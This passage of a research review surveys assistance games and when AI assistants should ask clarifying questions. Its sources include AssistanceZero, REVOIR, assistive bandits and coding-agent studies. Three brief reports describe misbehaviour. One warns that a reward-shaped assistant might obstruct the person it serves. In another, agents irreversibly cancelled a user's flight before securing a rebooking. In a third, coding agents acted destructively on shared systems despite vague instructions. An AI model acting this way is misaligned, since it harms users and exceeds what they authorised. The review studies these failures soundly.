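| Robot assumes the person builds as if alone | 75% | 75% |
| Robot assumes the person teaches | 62.5% | 100% |

Assuming that people teach works better here if more than a third of them do. Lazarski and Fisac acknowledge that earlier researchers questioned this assumption for similar reasons, but reply that making it leaves the robot more responsive to people whether or not the assumption is accurate. They have a point in this example, because a person who got the wrong shape could start on top next time, while a robot that doesn't make the assumption leaves some people with no way to get what they want.

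The person also has to teach consistently. By Lazarski and Fisac's formulas, a block at the side raises the robot's confidence in the wide shape to only about 40% if both players have a rationality coefficient of 1, but to about 85% if the person's coefficient is 5. They prove that one round of this reasoning is optimal when every goal has an action that identifies it and that action carries no penalty. They tested this by calculation, with two shapes and no human participants. A house has too many possible plans for one block to identify the right one.

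### Building a house from an unseen blueprint

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) addresses both objections using a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. The person sees the blueprint of a house and starts building it. The assistant sees what the person does but not the blueprint, and neither can send messages. The building space is 11 × 10 × 10 cells, and each cell holds one of ten block types, including air. There are about $10^{400}$ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work.

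The two players share a reward of +1 for each block placed or removed correctly and −1 for each mistake. If the assistant is right with probability $p$, its next block is worth $p - (1-p)$ on average, so an assistant that considers just that block should place it only if $p$ is above 50%. The assistant can become more confident by watching longer, but meanwhile the person does the work. It needs to know little about the plan to help with some jobs, such as digging a foundation, but a lot to add decorations.

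Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard algorithm that adjusts a program's behavior directly from the rewards it receives, but the resulting assistant barely helped. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, so the rewards mainly pushed it toward building almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but the researchers warn that such an assistant might learn to keep the person from building so it could place the blocks itself.

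The AssistanceZero algorithm learns to predict the goal separately from choosing what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go by simulating possible moves. AlphaZero can calculate the result of each move from the rules of the game. But the rules don't determine which blocks a person wants or what the person will do next, so AssistanceZero trains a neural network to predict both. The network gives a probability for each type of block in each cell of the finished house, and the program uses these predictions to simulate its options.

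The researchers tested each assistant with a simulated person on 1,000 runs, using houses that were not in the training set:

| Assistant | House completed | Blocks the person placed or removed | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best PPO version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Simulating moves mattered only during training, since the trained assistant did equally well without it during the test. A version without memory of earlier moves contributed nothing to the house on average. This suggests the full assistant was learning from what the person had done so far, not just building what most houses have in common.

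### The model of the person

Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of how people build. Two assumed that people act almost optimally for their goal, and one of these approximated the noisily rational choice model. Both predicted real players' moves poorly and built much too fast, finishing at least 96% of a house in five minutes, while real people finished 42%. Models trained only to imitate people predicted individual moves well but built too slowly, because small errors accumulated.

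The model that combined imitation with planning was the best compromise. It predicted moves almost as well as imitation alone and finished 75% of a house in ten minutes, compared with 80% for people. Assistants trained with this kind of model also worked best with the other simulated people, while those trained with the two near-optimal models worked worst. Noisy rationality is convenient for interpreting an answer to a comparison query, but these results are evidence against using it to predict hundreds of moves in a row.

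The imitation data came from only five people playing 18 games. This was enough to train a usable model, which is encouraging, but everyone in those games was copying a visible blueprint. People who were still deciding what to build would probably be harder to predict.

The researchers used the combined model to simulate the person and compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained more like today's AI tools. One predicted the person's next action and took it when confident, like software that autocompletes code. The other started from the first and then learned to imitate a human expert assistant. The simulated person needed 245 block actions alone, 240 and 241 with these two assistants, and 179 with AssistanceZero. The comparison somewhat favors AssistanceZero, which could practice in simulation, while the second assistant had only nine recorded games of the expert to learn from. The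 researchers left out training on human comparisons, partly because people would find it hard to judge a single action, such as a step to the left.

### How people got on with it

Sixteen people then tested the assistants. After a practice round, each person built the same house four more times: alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero, and with a human expert who couldn't see the blueprint. The researchers varied the order and told participants nothing about the assistant they were playing with.

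Participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. They also placed and removed significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when building alone. The expert had the same information as AssistanceZero, so the gap between their ratings shows that an assistant can learn more from watching than AssistanceZero did.

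The assistant learned several things without asking verbal questions. When a player outlined the foundation of a house, it dug out the rest. It worked out a roof's structure from the first few blocks and completed it while the player built another part. In one game it built the walls too high. When the player removed one block, the assistant worked out the right height and removed the other extra blocks. This ability to learn from corrections particularly impressed participants.

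The assistant can learn so much from one correction because houses are regular. If one block at the top of a wall is wrong, the rest of that row probably is too, and an assistant that has seen many houses in training can infer this. The overbuilt wall also worked rather like a question, since the assistant proposed a height by building it and the player rejected it. Unlike a question, the wall took several blocks to put up and several more actions to undo. The reward function counts progress on the house and not the person's effort, so a mistake that someone later undoes only delays the team.

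Nobody tested whether asking "how high are the walls?" would have worked better, because the assistant has no way to ask questions in the game. The study therefore shows that an assistant can be useful by watching alone, but not that watching is better than asking. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in the same way, which would give them a reason to ask clarifying questions.

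### Questions without words

An assistant can also look for evidence instead of waiting for it. In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019) trained two programs together to collect objects on a small grid. Only one, the principal, was told which of two kinds to collect. The pair earned 1 point for each correct object and lost 1 for each wrong one, and each game lasted ten steps. The programs could not send messages, so they could communicate only by moving.

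In one version, each program could see only the cells next to it. The assistant learned to follow the principal until the principal's behavior revealed the target, and then collected objects by itself. In another version, the principal lost points for moving. The assistant learned from the principal's first moves, or from its staying still, and then did nearly all the collecting. The assistant earned 3.2 of the pair's 3.6 points, while a principal trained to work alone earned 1.2.

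When the assistant already knew the target in half the games, a behavior very close to asking a question emerged. The principal could not tell whether the assistant needed help, and moving was penalized, so the principal had little reason to volunteer information. An assistant that didn't know the target moved into the principal's view. The principal then moved until it could see the object, and took one more step towards the object only if the assistant should collect it. Nobody had programmed this exchange, which emerged because the assistant sometimes lacked information that the principal would not otherwise have offered.

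Woodward and colleagues also paired ten people with ten trained assistants, in a version of the game with images and no movement penalty. Each person played 20 games with an assistant and 20 without. People averaged 4.2 points with an assistant and 3.8 alone. In 12% of the assisted games, the assistant collected only the wrong kind of object. In the other assisted games, people and assistants scored about as well as two programs that had trained together, so the assistants' main problem was working out what people wanted.

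The researchers attribute these errors to habits the programs developed with their training partners. For example, pairs from different training runs learned to start in different directions. The wordless question probably has the same weakness, because a person who has never seen it may not recognize the robot's move into view as a question. The researchers didn't test the question on people. They suggest training each assistant with many different partners, which should make such habits less useful.

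### How well two players can learn to signal

Woodward and colleagues' programs found their signals by trial and error, with no guarantee that the signals were good. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) provides the first efficient algorithms with such a guarantee for a repeated game. In each round, the person has a wish $\theta$, which may change between rounds, and takes an action. The assistant sees the action but not the wish, and responds. Both then see the reward.

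The person's action affects the reward directly, and the assistant can also learn something about the person's wish from it. To work well together, the person needs a rule for choosing an action based on the wish, and the assistant needs a matching rule for choosing a response based on that action. Even with ten possible wishes, five actions for the person and five responses for the assistant, there are $5^{10} \times 5^{5}$ pairs of rules, or about 30 billion, so they can't try them all.

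The algorithms avoid this search by using diminishing returns. If the assistant already has good responses to some of the person's actions, one more response adds less than it would have added at the start. This property makes it possible to find a good set of responses quickly, though not always the best one. The measure of success is assistance regret:

$$\alpha \cdot (\text{reward of the best fixed pair of rules}) - (\text{reward the players earned})$$

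The guarantee holds for $\alpha = 1 - 1/e$, or about 63%. Over time, the players' average reward approaches or exceeds 63% of what the best fixed rules would have earned. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher share unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false.

The person's algorithm keeps the same rule for long stretches, and the assistant's algorithm adapts quickly when it changes. Over $T$ rounds the total regret grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$, so the average shortfall per round halves when the game lasts 16 times as long. If the players agree on a code beforehand, the person can announce each new rule with a short series of actions. This explicit communication greatly reduces trial and error, even though the players already have the same goal. Regret then grows roughly as $T^{1/2}$, so the average shortfall halves when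 the game lasts only four times as long.

These results don't apply directly to an assistant like the one in Minecraft. In this model, the assistant sees the reward after every round, but a real assistant often has to guess whether the person was pleased. The guarantee also holds only if the person follows their half of the algorithm, which takes far more calculation than anyone would do in their head, and if the person's wishes don't depend on what the assistant did earlier.

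### When people are still finding out what they like

All of these games assume that the person knows what they want, but people often find out only by trying things. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies the simplest case. In a standard multi-armed bandit problem, someone chooses repeatedly among options with unknown average rewards. In the assistive version, the person requests an option, the assistant provides either that one or another, and the person experiences the result. The assistant sees the requests but not how much the person enjoyed each result.

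Suppose an assistant asks someone which lunch they will like best at a new canteen. On the first day, they have tried none of the lunches and can only guess, so even an honest answer is useless. Asking again two weeks later can help, because by then they may have tried several.

An assistant that ignores this learning can draw the wrong conclusion from what a person chooses. Suppose the person would enjoy the usual soup 60% of the time and the curry 80% of the time, but dislikes the first curry they try. If they always pick whatever has been best so far, they never order curry again, and an assistant that treats their requests as settled preferences will keep serving soup. Chan and colleagues prove that this can happen with a simple assistant that always provides the most requested option, and that the loss may continue forever.

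An assistant that accounts for the person still learning what they like can serve the curry again. After nine more tries, there is a 74% chance that the person has enjoyed more than 60% of their curries and will start asking for it. More generally, Chan and colleagues show that an assistant can find the best option in the long run by returning to every option occasionally, but less and less often, and otherwise providing whatever the person has requested most. This works as long as the person most often requests the option they have enjoyed most on average so far.

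In one variant, the assistant could either choose an option itself or let the person choose. After training, it first chose all the options about equally often, so that the person could learn about them. It then let the person choose and watched. For the remaining rounds, it chose the option that seemed best. An assistant trained to help someone who already knew their preferences skipped the first stage.

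Chan and colleagues simulated people who learned in five different ways. There were four options and 50 rounds, and each round gave a reward of 0 or 1. The table shows how much the assistant changed the total reward compared with leaving the person alone.

| How the simulated person learns | Assistant has the right model | Assistant assumes the person already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best option so far, with occasional random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
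| Repeats an option after a success, switches after a failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each option as often as it is likely to be the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favors options that might still turn out well, with some noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Follows a near-optimal learning strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

For three of the five kinds of learner, an assistant that made the wrong assumption estimated the rewards less accurately after watching five choices than before watching any. Assuming the wrong kind of learning often did harm too, so an assistant needs a fairly good idea of how people learn.

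A learner who switches after every failure does poorly alone, because they abandon even the best option when it fails. With the right assistant, the pair can do as well as an ideal player who sees every reward, because the assistant can tell from each request whether the last try succeeded. In simulation, this pair scored 3.5 points less in total than always picking the best option would have, compared with 3.2 points less for the best learner working alone. Across twelve learning strategies, the more a person's early choices revealed about the best option, the better the pair did (a correlation of −0.82 between information and total shortfall).

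The assistant would get the same information if it asked "did you like it?" after each try and the person answered honestly. So the result also supports asking, as long as the question comes after the experience. We can't tell from it how often people would tolerate the question, because the simulated people answered through requests they were making anyway.

No real people took part in these experiments. In a 2026 retrospective, Chan still thought it important to model how people learn what they like, but worried that the paper's setting was too simple to be interesting. Chan would have replaced several of the theorems with a test on human data, and noted that the paper left open how to build human learning into a practical algorithm. Little work in AI safety has followed up on the paper, which Chan thinks is mainly because assistance games are hard to apply to large models and complicated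 settings. AssistanceZero has since made some progress on this, but only for people who start with a finished blueprint.

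## Language-model assistants that choose between asking and acting

The Minecraft assistant had no way to ask how high the walls should be, so it built them and let the player object. An assistant based on a language model can either ask what the user meant or act on its best guess and see whether the user corrects it. Most earlier work on clarifying questions assumed that the conversation ends once the assistant acts, so it left out corrections. REVOIR, the method of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, includes corrections and compares asking with acting at every turn.

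### How REVOIR decides

The question "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th Street?" is ambiguous because Edmund Gwenn played him in the 1947 film and Richard Attenborough in the 1994 remake. Nobody could list in advance everything that users might mean, so REVOIR has a language model write out possible intentions as sentences, five of them in the question-answering tests. The model scores each one from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation so far. These scores, rescaled to sum to one, serve as the assistant's belief about what the user means.

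REVOIR then drafts an answer and five possible questions. For each question, the model writes the reply that a user with each intention would give. After every simulated reply, REVOIR updates the belief, drafts a new answer, and has the model score that answer against each intention. It handles corrections the same way, by simulating what a user with each intention would say to the drafted answer.

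Let $R(b)$ be the expected score of the answer REVOIR would give under belief $b$, and $w_{\max}$ the weight of the likeliest intention. Let $R_{\text{cor}}$ be the expected score of its second answer, averaged over the simulated corrections. If $c_{\text{ask}}$ is the cost of a question and its reply, and $c_{\text{cor}}$ the cost of a correction, then

$$V^{\text{act}}(b) = R(b) + (1 - w_{\max})\,(R_{\text{cor}} - c_{\text{cor}})$$

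$$V^{\text{ask}}(b) = \mathbb{E}_y\big[V^{\text{act}}(b_y)\big] - c_{\text{ask}}$$

where $b_y$ is the belief after reply $y$. REVOIR asks only if $V^{\text{ask}}$ is greater than $V^{\text{act}}$. If the first answer is final, the second term of $V^{\text{act}}$ drops out.

In the Santa example, suppose REVOIR gives the 1947 film a weight of 60% and the remake 40%. A right answer is worth 1, a wrong one 0, and each question or correction subtracts 0.1 for the burden on the user. If the first answer is final, answering "Edmund Gwenn" is worth 0.6 on average. Asking "which film?" is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so REVOIR asks. If the user can correct the answer, answering is worth 0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.96 on average, because the user has to make a correction only when the guess is wrong. REVOIR therefore answers at once.

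The question-answering tests penalized messages by length. In the main runs, the penalty was zero up to 100 words for the assistant's messages and 50 for the user's, then rose steadily to 1 at twice those lengths. REVOIR acts when asking and acting are tied.

### Ambiguous questions

The first experiment used CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions with their possible meanings. GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, played the user and had the intended meaning of each question. It also scored the final answers from 0 to 1.

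Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared REVOIR with three other ways of deciding when to ask. The first is ReAct, a prompting method in which the model reasons in words and decides whether to ask. The second asks until the belief is concentrated enough to pass a fixed threshold. The third is REVOIR with information gain in place of the expected score. The table shows the results for a small model, Llama-3.1-8B.

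| Method | Questions, first answer final | Score | Questions, user can correct | Corrections | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 3.80 | 0.541 | 4.45 | 0.64 | 0.568 |
| Fixed threshold | 3.86 | 0.522 | 9.91 | 1.95 | 0.541 |
| Information gain | 1.96 | 0.526 | 2.24 | 1.39 | 0.560 |
| REVOIR | 1.94 | 0.537 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.564 |

The scores are close together, partly because the model had little room to improve. It scored 0.495 when it answered without asking anything and 0.619 when it saw the correct answer and only had to rephrase it. With this small model, REVOIR's answers were no better than ReAct's, but REVOIR asked about half as many questions when the first answer was final and less than a quarter as many when the user could correct that answer.

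Larger models made better use of the method. With Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-5.4-mini, REVOIR's answers scored higher than those of every ReAct version when the first answer was final. Information gain and the fixed threshold scored nearly as well, but with GPT-5.4-mini they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR because both are designed to reduce uncertainty rather than to improve the answer. A fixed threshold also needs retuning for each task and each penalty for asking a question. Dong and colleagues' rule, which also weighs a question's value against this penalty but ignores corrections, needed no tuning and matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 tests.

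This simulation takes computing power. With the small model, REVOIR used about 10,600 tokens (word fragments) per conversation, compared with about 2,600 for ReAct. The extra computation seems worthwhile to spare someone two or three questions, though it would add a delay.

GPT-5.4-mini noticed less often that a request was ambiguous when it reasoned for longer. When the researchers raised its reasoning effort above the "low" setting, ReAct asked very few questions, and its answers did not consistently improve. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues think that the model uses the extra reasoning to write a better answer, not to check whether it has understood the question.

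Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite avoided the choice by covering several interpretations in one answer. Asked about Santa, it listed the actors from four versions of the film. With more than minimal reasoning, such answers scored higher than every method that asked questions, partly because the judge did not penalize length. For a question like this one, two names in one sentence may well be the best reply. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) count clarifying questions as a way for assistants to support human agency, but acknowledge that experienced users may prefer one useful answer based on assumptions. An assistant can't cover several interpretations this way when it has to cancel a ticket or delete a file.

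### Household tasks

In the second experiment, an assistant prepared meals in a text-based simulation of a house. A request such as "prepare an omelet for breakfast" came with hidden preferences, like non-dairy milk or drinks served first. The score was the share of those preferences that the finished meal satisfied. A language model again played the user, but nobody could correct the result. The table shows the scores for simulated users whose preferences the assistant had not seen before.

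| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
| ReAct | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| Reflection-DPO, fine-tuned to ask | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Always asks | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR without examples | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| REVOIR with examples of other users | 56.0% | 2.0 |
| Told all the preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

For users who were among the examples, REVOIR reached 58.8%, against 44.1% for Reflection-DPO. It therefore satisfied 13 to 15 percentage points more of the preferences than Reflection-DPO, while asking about a fifth as many questions. REVOIR was also at a disadvantage, because it had to ask all its questions before starting to cook, while the other methods could ask along the way.

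REVOIR beat the assistant that always asked by six points, but only when its prompt included examples of other users' preferences, which the other assistant did not have. Without those examples, REVOIR matched it with a tenth of the questions. Here, knowing what people tend to want in a kitchen helped more than asking twenty further questions.

REVOIR's results depended just as much on how it stored its belief as on its rule for when to ask. In one version, each hypothesis was a complete set of preferences. Without examples, that version satisfied 33–36%, no better than ReAct. The scores in the table come from a version that keeps a separate probability for each preference, so an answer about milk changes only what the assistant believes about milk.

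### Training a model to ask informative questions

REVOIR works out the value of a question each time, without any training. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a small language model to ask good questions on behalf of a customer-service agent. The agent books flights or handles shop orders for a simulated user whose request is vague. After each of the agent's actions, the small model can ask the user a question or stay silent.

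Its reward for a question $Q$ with answer $A$ is

$$\frac{1}{L}\Big[\log P(G \mid x, Q, A) - \log P(G \mid x)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the conversation so far and $G$ is a written description, $L$ tokens long, of what the user really wants. The reward is positive if the exchange made that description more probable under the model, and zero if the model asked nothing. Averaged over everything the user might want and answer, the reward would equal the expected information gain. The simulated user had to be strict, because a user who explains everything in response to any question would reward careless questions as much as good ones.

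| Who asks the questions | Questions per task | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 15.4% |
| Small model before training | 4.2 | 14.9% |
| Small model trained to please a judge of question quality | 2.9 | 13.2% |
| Small model trained on information gain | 1.3 | 17.8% |

Training made the model ask less and help more, but the gain was small, at about two more of the 115 shop tasks and one or two more of the 50 airline tasks, averaged over three runs. Across agents built on five different language models, the average gain was 3.7 percentage points. It is clearer that questions that merely sounded sensible did not help the agent, and they may have distracted it.

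### When a correction can replace a question

REVOIR was the only method in the ambiguous-question tests that clearly relied less on questions once the user could correct it. In the main runs with the small model, it went from 1.94 questions to 1.00 question and 1.25 corrections, so total interruptions rose slightly. Total interruptions fell at all six of the more generous word limits tested. At the most generous limit, REVOIR went from 5.57 questions to 2.58 questions and 1.27 corrections, and its answers were slightly better.

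This depends on users objecting whenever REVOIR's best guess is wrong, which the formula for $V^{\text{act}}$ assumes by using $1 - w_{\max}$ as the chance of a correction. The formula also assumes that the wrong action does no damage before the user corrects it. The general framework can include such damage in its costs, but the experiments counted only words.

Suppose a traveller with two tickets for Friday writes "cancel my Friday ticket", and the assistant's best guess is right with probability $p$. Let $d$ be the chance that the traveller notices a mistake and explains it, and $h$ the harm that no correction can undo. With perfect information after a correction, acting first is worth

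$$p + (1-p)\,\big[d\,(1 - c_{\text{cor}}) - h\big]$$

With the numbers from the Santa example, asking is worth 0.9, and acting is worth 0.96 if the traveller catches every mistake and the airline reinstates the ticket for free. Asking is better if the traveller catches fewer than about 83% of mistakes, or if a wrong cancellation does lasting harm of more than 0.15, which is less than a sixth of the value of a correct one.

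Real people probably catch fewer mistakes than simulated users do. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had nine people read logged conversations, told them what the user had meant, and asked whether the last answer would have satisfied them. People agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 conversations. But they would have accepted ten of the 18 answers that the simulated user rejected. Six of those ten looked satisfactory but conflicted with what the user had meant, so people would have left those errors uncorrected.

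People who notice a mistake often don't explain it. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, had 19 people play the operator of a business, such as a delivery service, while a language model planned the day's work. The operators knew facts that the model did not, for example that one van had to be back by 10:00. The software flagged any plan that conflicted with one of these facts, but 43% of the operators' replies to a wrong plan left out the fact that would have corrected it. An ordinary simulated user left it out in 7% of replies. Tests that use such a simulated user therefore make people's corrections look more informative than they are.

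A bare "no" is sometimes enough. The traveller has only two tickets, so rejecting one identifies the other. In the sessions with people, up to two rounds of revision cut the share of unworkable plans from 33% to 8%, including cases where people replied tersely. These were fairly small problems, and a "no" helps much less when hundreds of things could be wrong.

A user's correction comes too late if the agent has already done something irreversible. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next one. Some agents cancelled the flight, then found no suitable seat and reported the problem, leaving the user without a flight. The researchers built 263 pairs of tasks that differ in one detail, so that the agent should act in one version and refuse or ask in the other. An agent that always acts or always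 refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs.

### Do current assistants ask too little?

An assistant that followed REVOIR's rule, with the harm included, would ask more often when more was at stake, but coding agents barely do. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave five agents 69 maintenance jobs, such as deleting old branches of a code repository, wording each job in 32 ways to vary how clear the action or its target was and how much damage was possible. The agents acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would have stayed contained, and in 64.0% when it would have affected shared or live systems and been impossible to undo.

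The agents asked more when the target was unclear, but not nearly enough. With the vaguest targets ("the old one"), they still acted in 36% to 81% of runs, depending on the agent. Only 8.6% of those runs changed the right thing and nothing else. Overall, the share of runs that ended in a question ranged from 1.7% for DeepSeek-v4 to 44.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 in Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. How often a model asked also depended on the software around it. OpenAI's Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs inside OpenAI's own tool and in 10.5% inside another, possibly because only the first gives the model an explicit way to ask. Most of these models were small, and stronger ones may behave differently.

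Stronger models do ask questions, but they are bad at choosing which ones to ask. Tang and colleagues tested four recent models on 43 planning tasks, with a simulated operator that imitated how their human participants replied. Some of the hidden facts changed the best plan, while others sounded just as important but made no difference. Before their first plan, three of the models learned 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of those that didn't; the fourth hardly asked anything. On the large tasks, the models no longer favored the facts that mattered. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, asked 11 questions per large task and still learned only 37% of what it needed.

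Across all the tasks, 58% of GPT-6.1 Sol's first plans were unworkable, and the other models did worse. When the models had all the facts from the start, only 5–28% of first plans were unworkable. The test is harsher than most conversations in one respect, because the operator answered only specific questions. A model that asked "any other constraints?" got no useful answer, whereas a helpful colleague would probably have mentioned the van.

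*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much asking questions helps language models in software projects. Its 100 tasks were based on real freelance jobs that had each paid at least $4,000, and a language model played the client. GPT-5.6 Luna delivered working software in 6% of tasks when it asked nothing, 49% when it questioned the client, and 75% when it had the full requirements from the start. The strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, reached 67% by asking questions.

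The agents had instructions to ask, so these figures show what asking can achieve, not how often agents would ask unprompted. The client also had no chance to correct the work afterwards, and a single wrong detail failed the whole task, which makes asking look as valuable as possible. Still, the real conversations behind the tasks suggest that early questions suit this kind of work. On average, 69% of the requirements missing from a client's first message came up in the first quarter of the conversation.

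Simply making assistants ask more would not fix the problem. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that coding models that decide for themselves when to ask often miss necessary questions, while an older method, which asks whenever several draft programs behave differently, asks many unnecessary ones. In tests with a simulated user, *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that extra questions brought in irrelevant material that cancelled out whatever the agent learned from them. *CLEAT* (2026) compared methods that asked about vague instructions equally often and found that they differed a lot in how well they could tell vague instructions from clear ones.

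The best evidence from real users comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers about 500,000 Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Code stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 13% of stops were to clarify a vague request.

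Anthropic warns that Claude Code may have asked unnecessary questions or asked at the wrong moments. Users most often interrupted it to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), which hints at what it failed to ask. The percentages are rough because a language model classified all these reasons.

Experienced users seem to prefer correcting an assistant's work to answering its questions. They let Claude Code work without approving each step in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users, and interrupted it in around 9% of turns, compared with 5%. Acting first is a reasonable default for an agent if most of its mistakes can be undone, and in a separate sample of actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. But programmers can run the code to see whether it works. Someone who asks an assistant for a contract or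 a diagnosis may need as much expertise to spot a mistake as to do the work, so a question beforehand is more useful to them.

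## How many questions to ask before guessing the rest

REVOIR satisfied more of people's preferences in the kitchen when its prompt included examples of what other people liked. People who share some tastes tend to share others, so an assistant that knows what similar people want can ask a few questions and guess the rest. In *When to Ask a Question*, Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026) use a deliberately simple model to work out how many questions the assistant needs to ask.

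Suppose a traveller wants an itinerary with $n$ choices to settle, each between a cheap option and an expensive one. Travellers come from two groups. Those in the budget group start out preferring the cheap option every time, and those in the luxury group the expensive one. Each preference then flips with probability $p$, which is below 1/2, so a budget traveller may still want one expensive dinner. The assistant knows $p$ and the size of each group, but not which group this traveller belongs to. It asks about $k$ of the choices and guesses the others. If it gets $B$ of them wrong, the traveller's utility is

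$$U = n - k - B$$

The penalty for asking a question equals the reward for one correct choice, so asking helps only if the answer also improves the assistant's other guesses. The assistant can't ask which group the traveller belongs to. Park and colleagues justify this restriction by noting that groups often have no clear name and that people may not want to reveal their finances.

### Two groups of equal size

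With equal groups and no questions, every guess is right half the time, so the expected utility is $n/2$. After one question, the best guess is that the traveller's other preferences match the answer. Two preferences match if both flipped or neither did, which has probability $1 - 2p(1-p)$. One question therefore gives

$$\mathbb{E}[U] = (n-1)\,\big(1 - 2p(1-p)\big)$$

This is more than $n/2$ when

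$$p < \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-1}}\right)$$

With three choices to guess, asking one question is worthwhile if $p$ is below about 0.15. The limit rises to 1/3 with ten choices and about 0.41 with 30. When there are more choices to guess, one answer can improve more of the guesses, so even a fairly weak clue is worth asking for.

Stopping at two questions is never best when the groups are equal. If the two answers agree, the assistant guesses what it would have guessed after the first one, and if they disagree, it has to guess at random. A third answer can break the tie. With 30 choices and $p = 0.2$, three questions give 19.9 on average and one gives 19.7. With ten choices and $p = 0.1$, one question gives 7.4 and three give only 6.1.

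### How far other people's tastes can take an assistant

A few answers can reveal a lot even though real preferences don't fall into two neat groups. *Cold-Start Personalization via Training-Free Priors from Structured World Models* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes Pep, a system that learns from other users' complete profiles which preferences go together. Pep then asks a new user five questions and predicts the whole profile. Each profile covers 20 to 30 possible preferences, but each user cares about only two to four of them.

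Scores run from 0, for a reply written without knowing any of the user's preferences, to 100, for one written with the full profile. Assuming that everyone has average preferences, and asking no questions, scored 72–82 across four subjects. Pep scored 77–87. A language model trained by trial and error to ask five questions scored 55–76, which was worse than assuming average preferences in three of the subjects. Without its knowledge of which preferences go together, Pep barely improved with further questions. Choosing the questions carefully mattered less than this knowledge, saving about one question compared with choosing at random. The users were simulated and answered from fixed profiles.

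A study with real people also found that information about the individual added little on average. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited back 530 people who had rated language models' replies two years earlier and had them compare four models without knowing which was which. People preferred a model trained on everyone's pooled ratings to a generic one. A model that also adapted to each person's ratings did only marginally better than the pooled one. Even so, participants viewed systems that ask people for their preferences more favorably than systems that infer them from chat history or demographics.

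These averages can hide large losses for a few people. Bose and colleagues describe two users who ask what to take for a headache. One is a marathon runner who wants ibuprofen. The other is a pregnant woman who has to avoid it and may not know that. Park and colleagues' model counts every wrong guess equally, so recommending ibuprofen to her would count the same as recommending the wrong restaurant.

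### When one group is much larger

Suppose 90% of travellers belong to the luxury group, there are ten choices, and $p = 0.05$. If the assistant doesn't ask, its best guess is the expensive option every time.

| | Luxury traveller | Budget traveller | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 9.5 | 0.5 | 8.6 |
| One question | 8.1 | 8.1 | 8.1 |

One question would raise a budget traveller's utility by 7.6 and lower a luxury traveller's by 1.4. But there are nine luxury travellers for every budget one, so asking lowers average utility, and the best policy on average is to ask nobody. Budget travellers then get an itinerary that is almost entirely wrong for them. Even asking travellers directly which group they belong to, with the same penalty for asking, would give an average utility of only 8.5.

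With ten choices and a 90% majority, no value of $p$ makes asking worthwhile on average. With 30 choices it can be, because the answer improves more guesses. At $p = 0.05$, asking one question gives 26.2, compared with 25.8 for asking none. But if $p$ is 0.1 or more, a single answer of "cheap" won't change the assistant's guess, however many choices there are. As in the train example, the answer has to be more reliable than what the assistant already believes.

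Reward models trained on simulated users' choices show a similar gap. *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested several that are supposed to adapt to each user. On one benchmark, two of them correctly predicted 77–78% of choices by users with common preferences but only 31–34% by users with uncommon ones. Random guessing would get 50%, so for users with uncommon preferences, these models mostly predicted the option the user didn't want. A third method got 78% right for users with common preferences and 70% for those with uncommon ones.

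To fix this, Zhao and colleagues train a separate model for each group, then train a single model to match all of them. The single model reached 79% and 74%, so users with uncommon preferences gained without a noticeable loss to the others. The developer needs to know users' groups only during training.

Recommender systems that rely on behavior alone have the same weakness. *Transparency, Privacy, and Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2024) reports that two common algorithms made less accurate recommendations to Last.fm listeners with unusual tastes than to mainstream listeners, but one subgroup of the unusual listeners got better recommendations than the mainstream listeners did. A rare taste may be easy to predict if the few people who have it agree with one another.

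### Giving more weight to people who do badly

A designer who cares about budget travellers can stop maximizing the average. Park and colleagues use a standard formula from economics:

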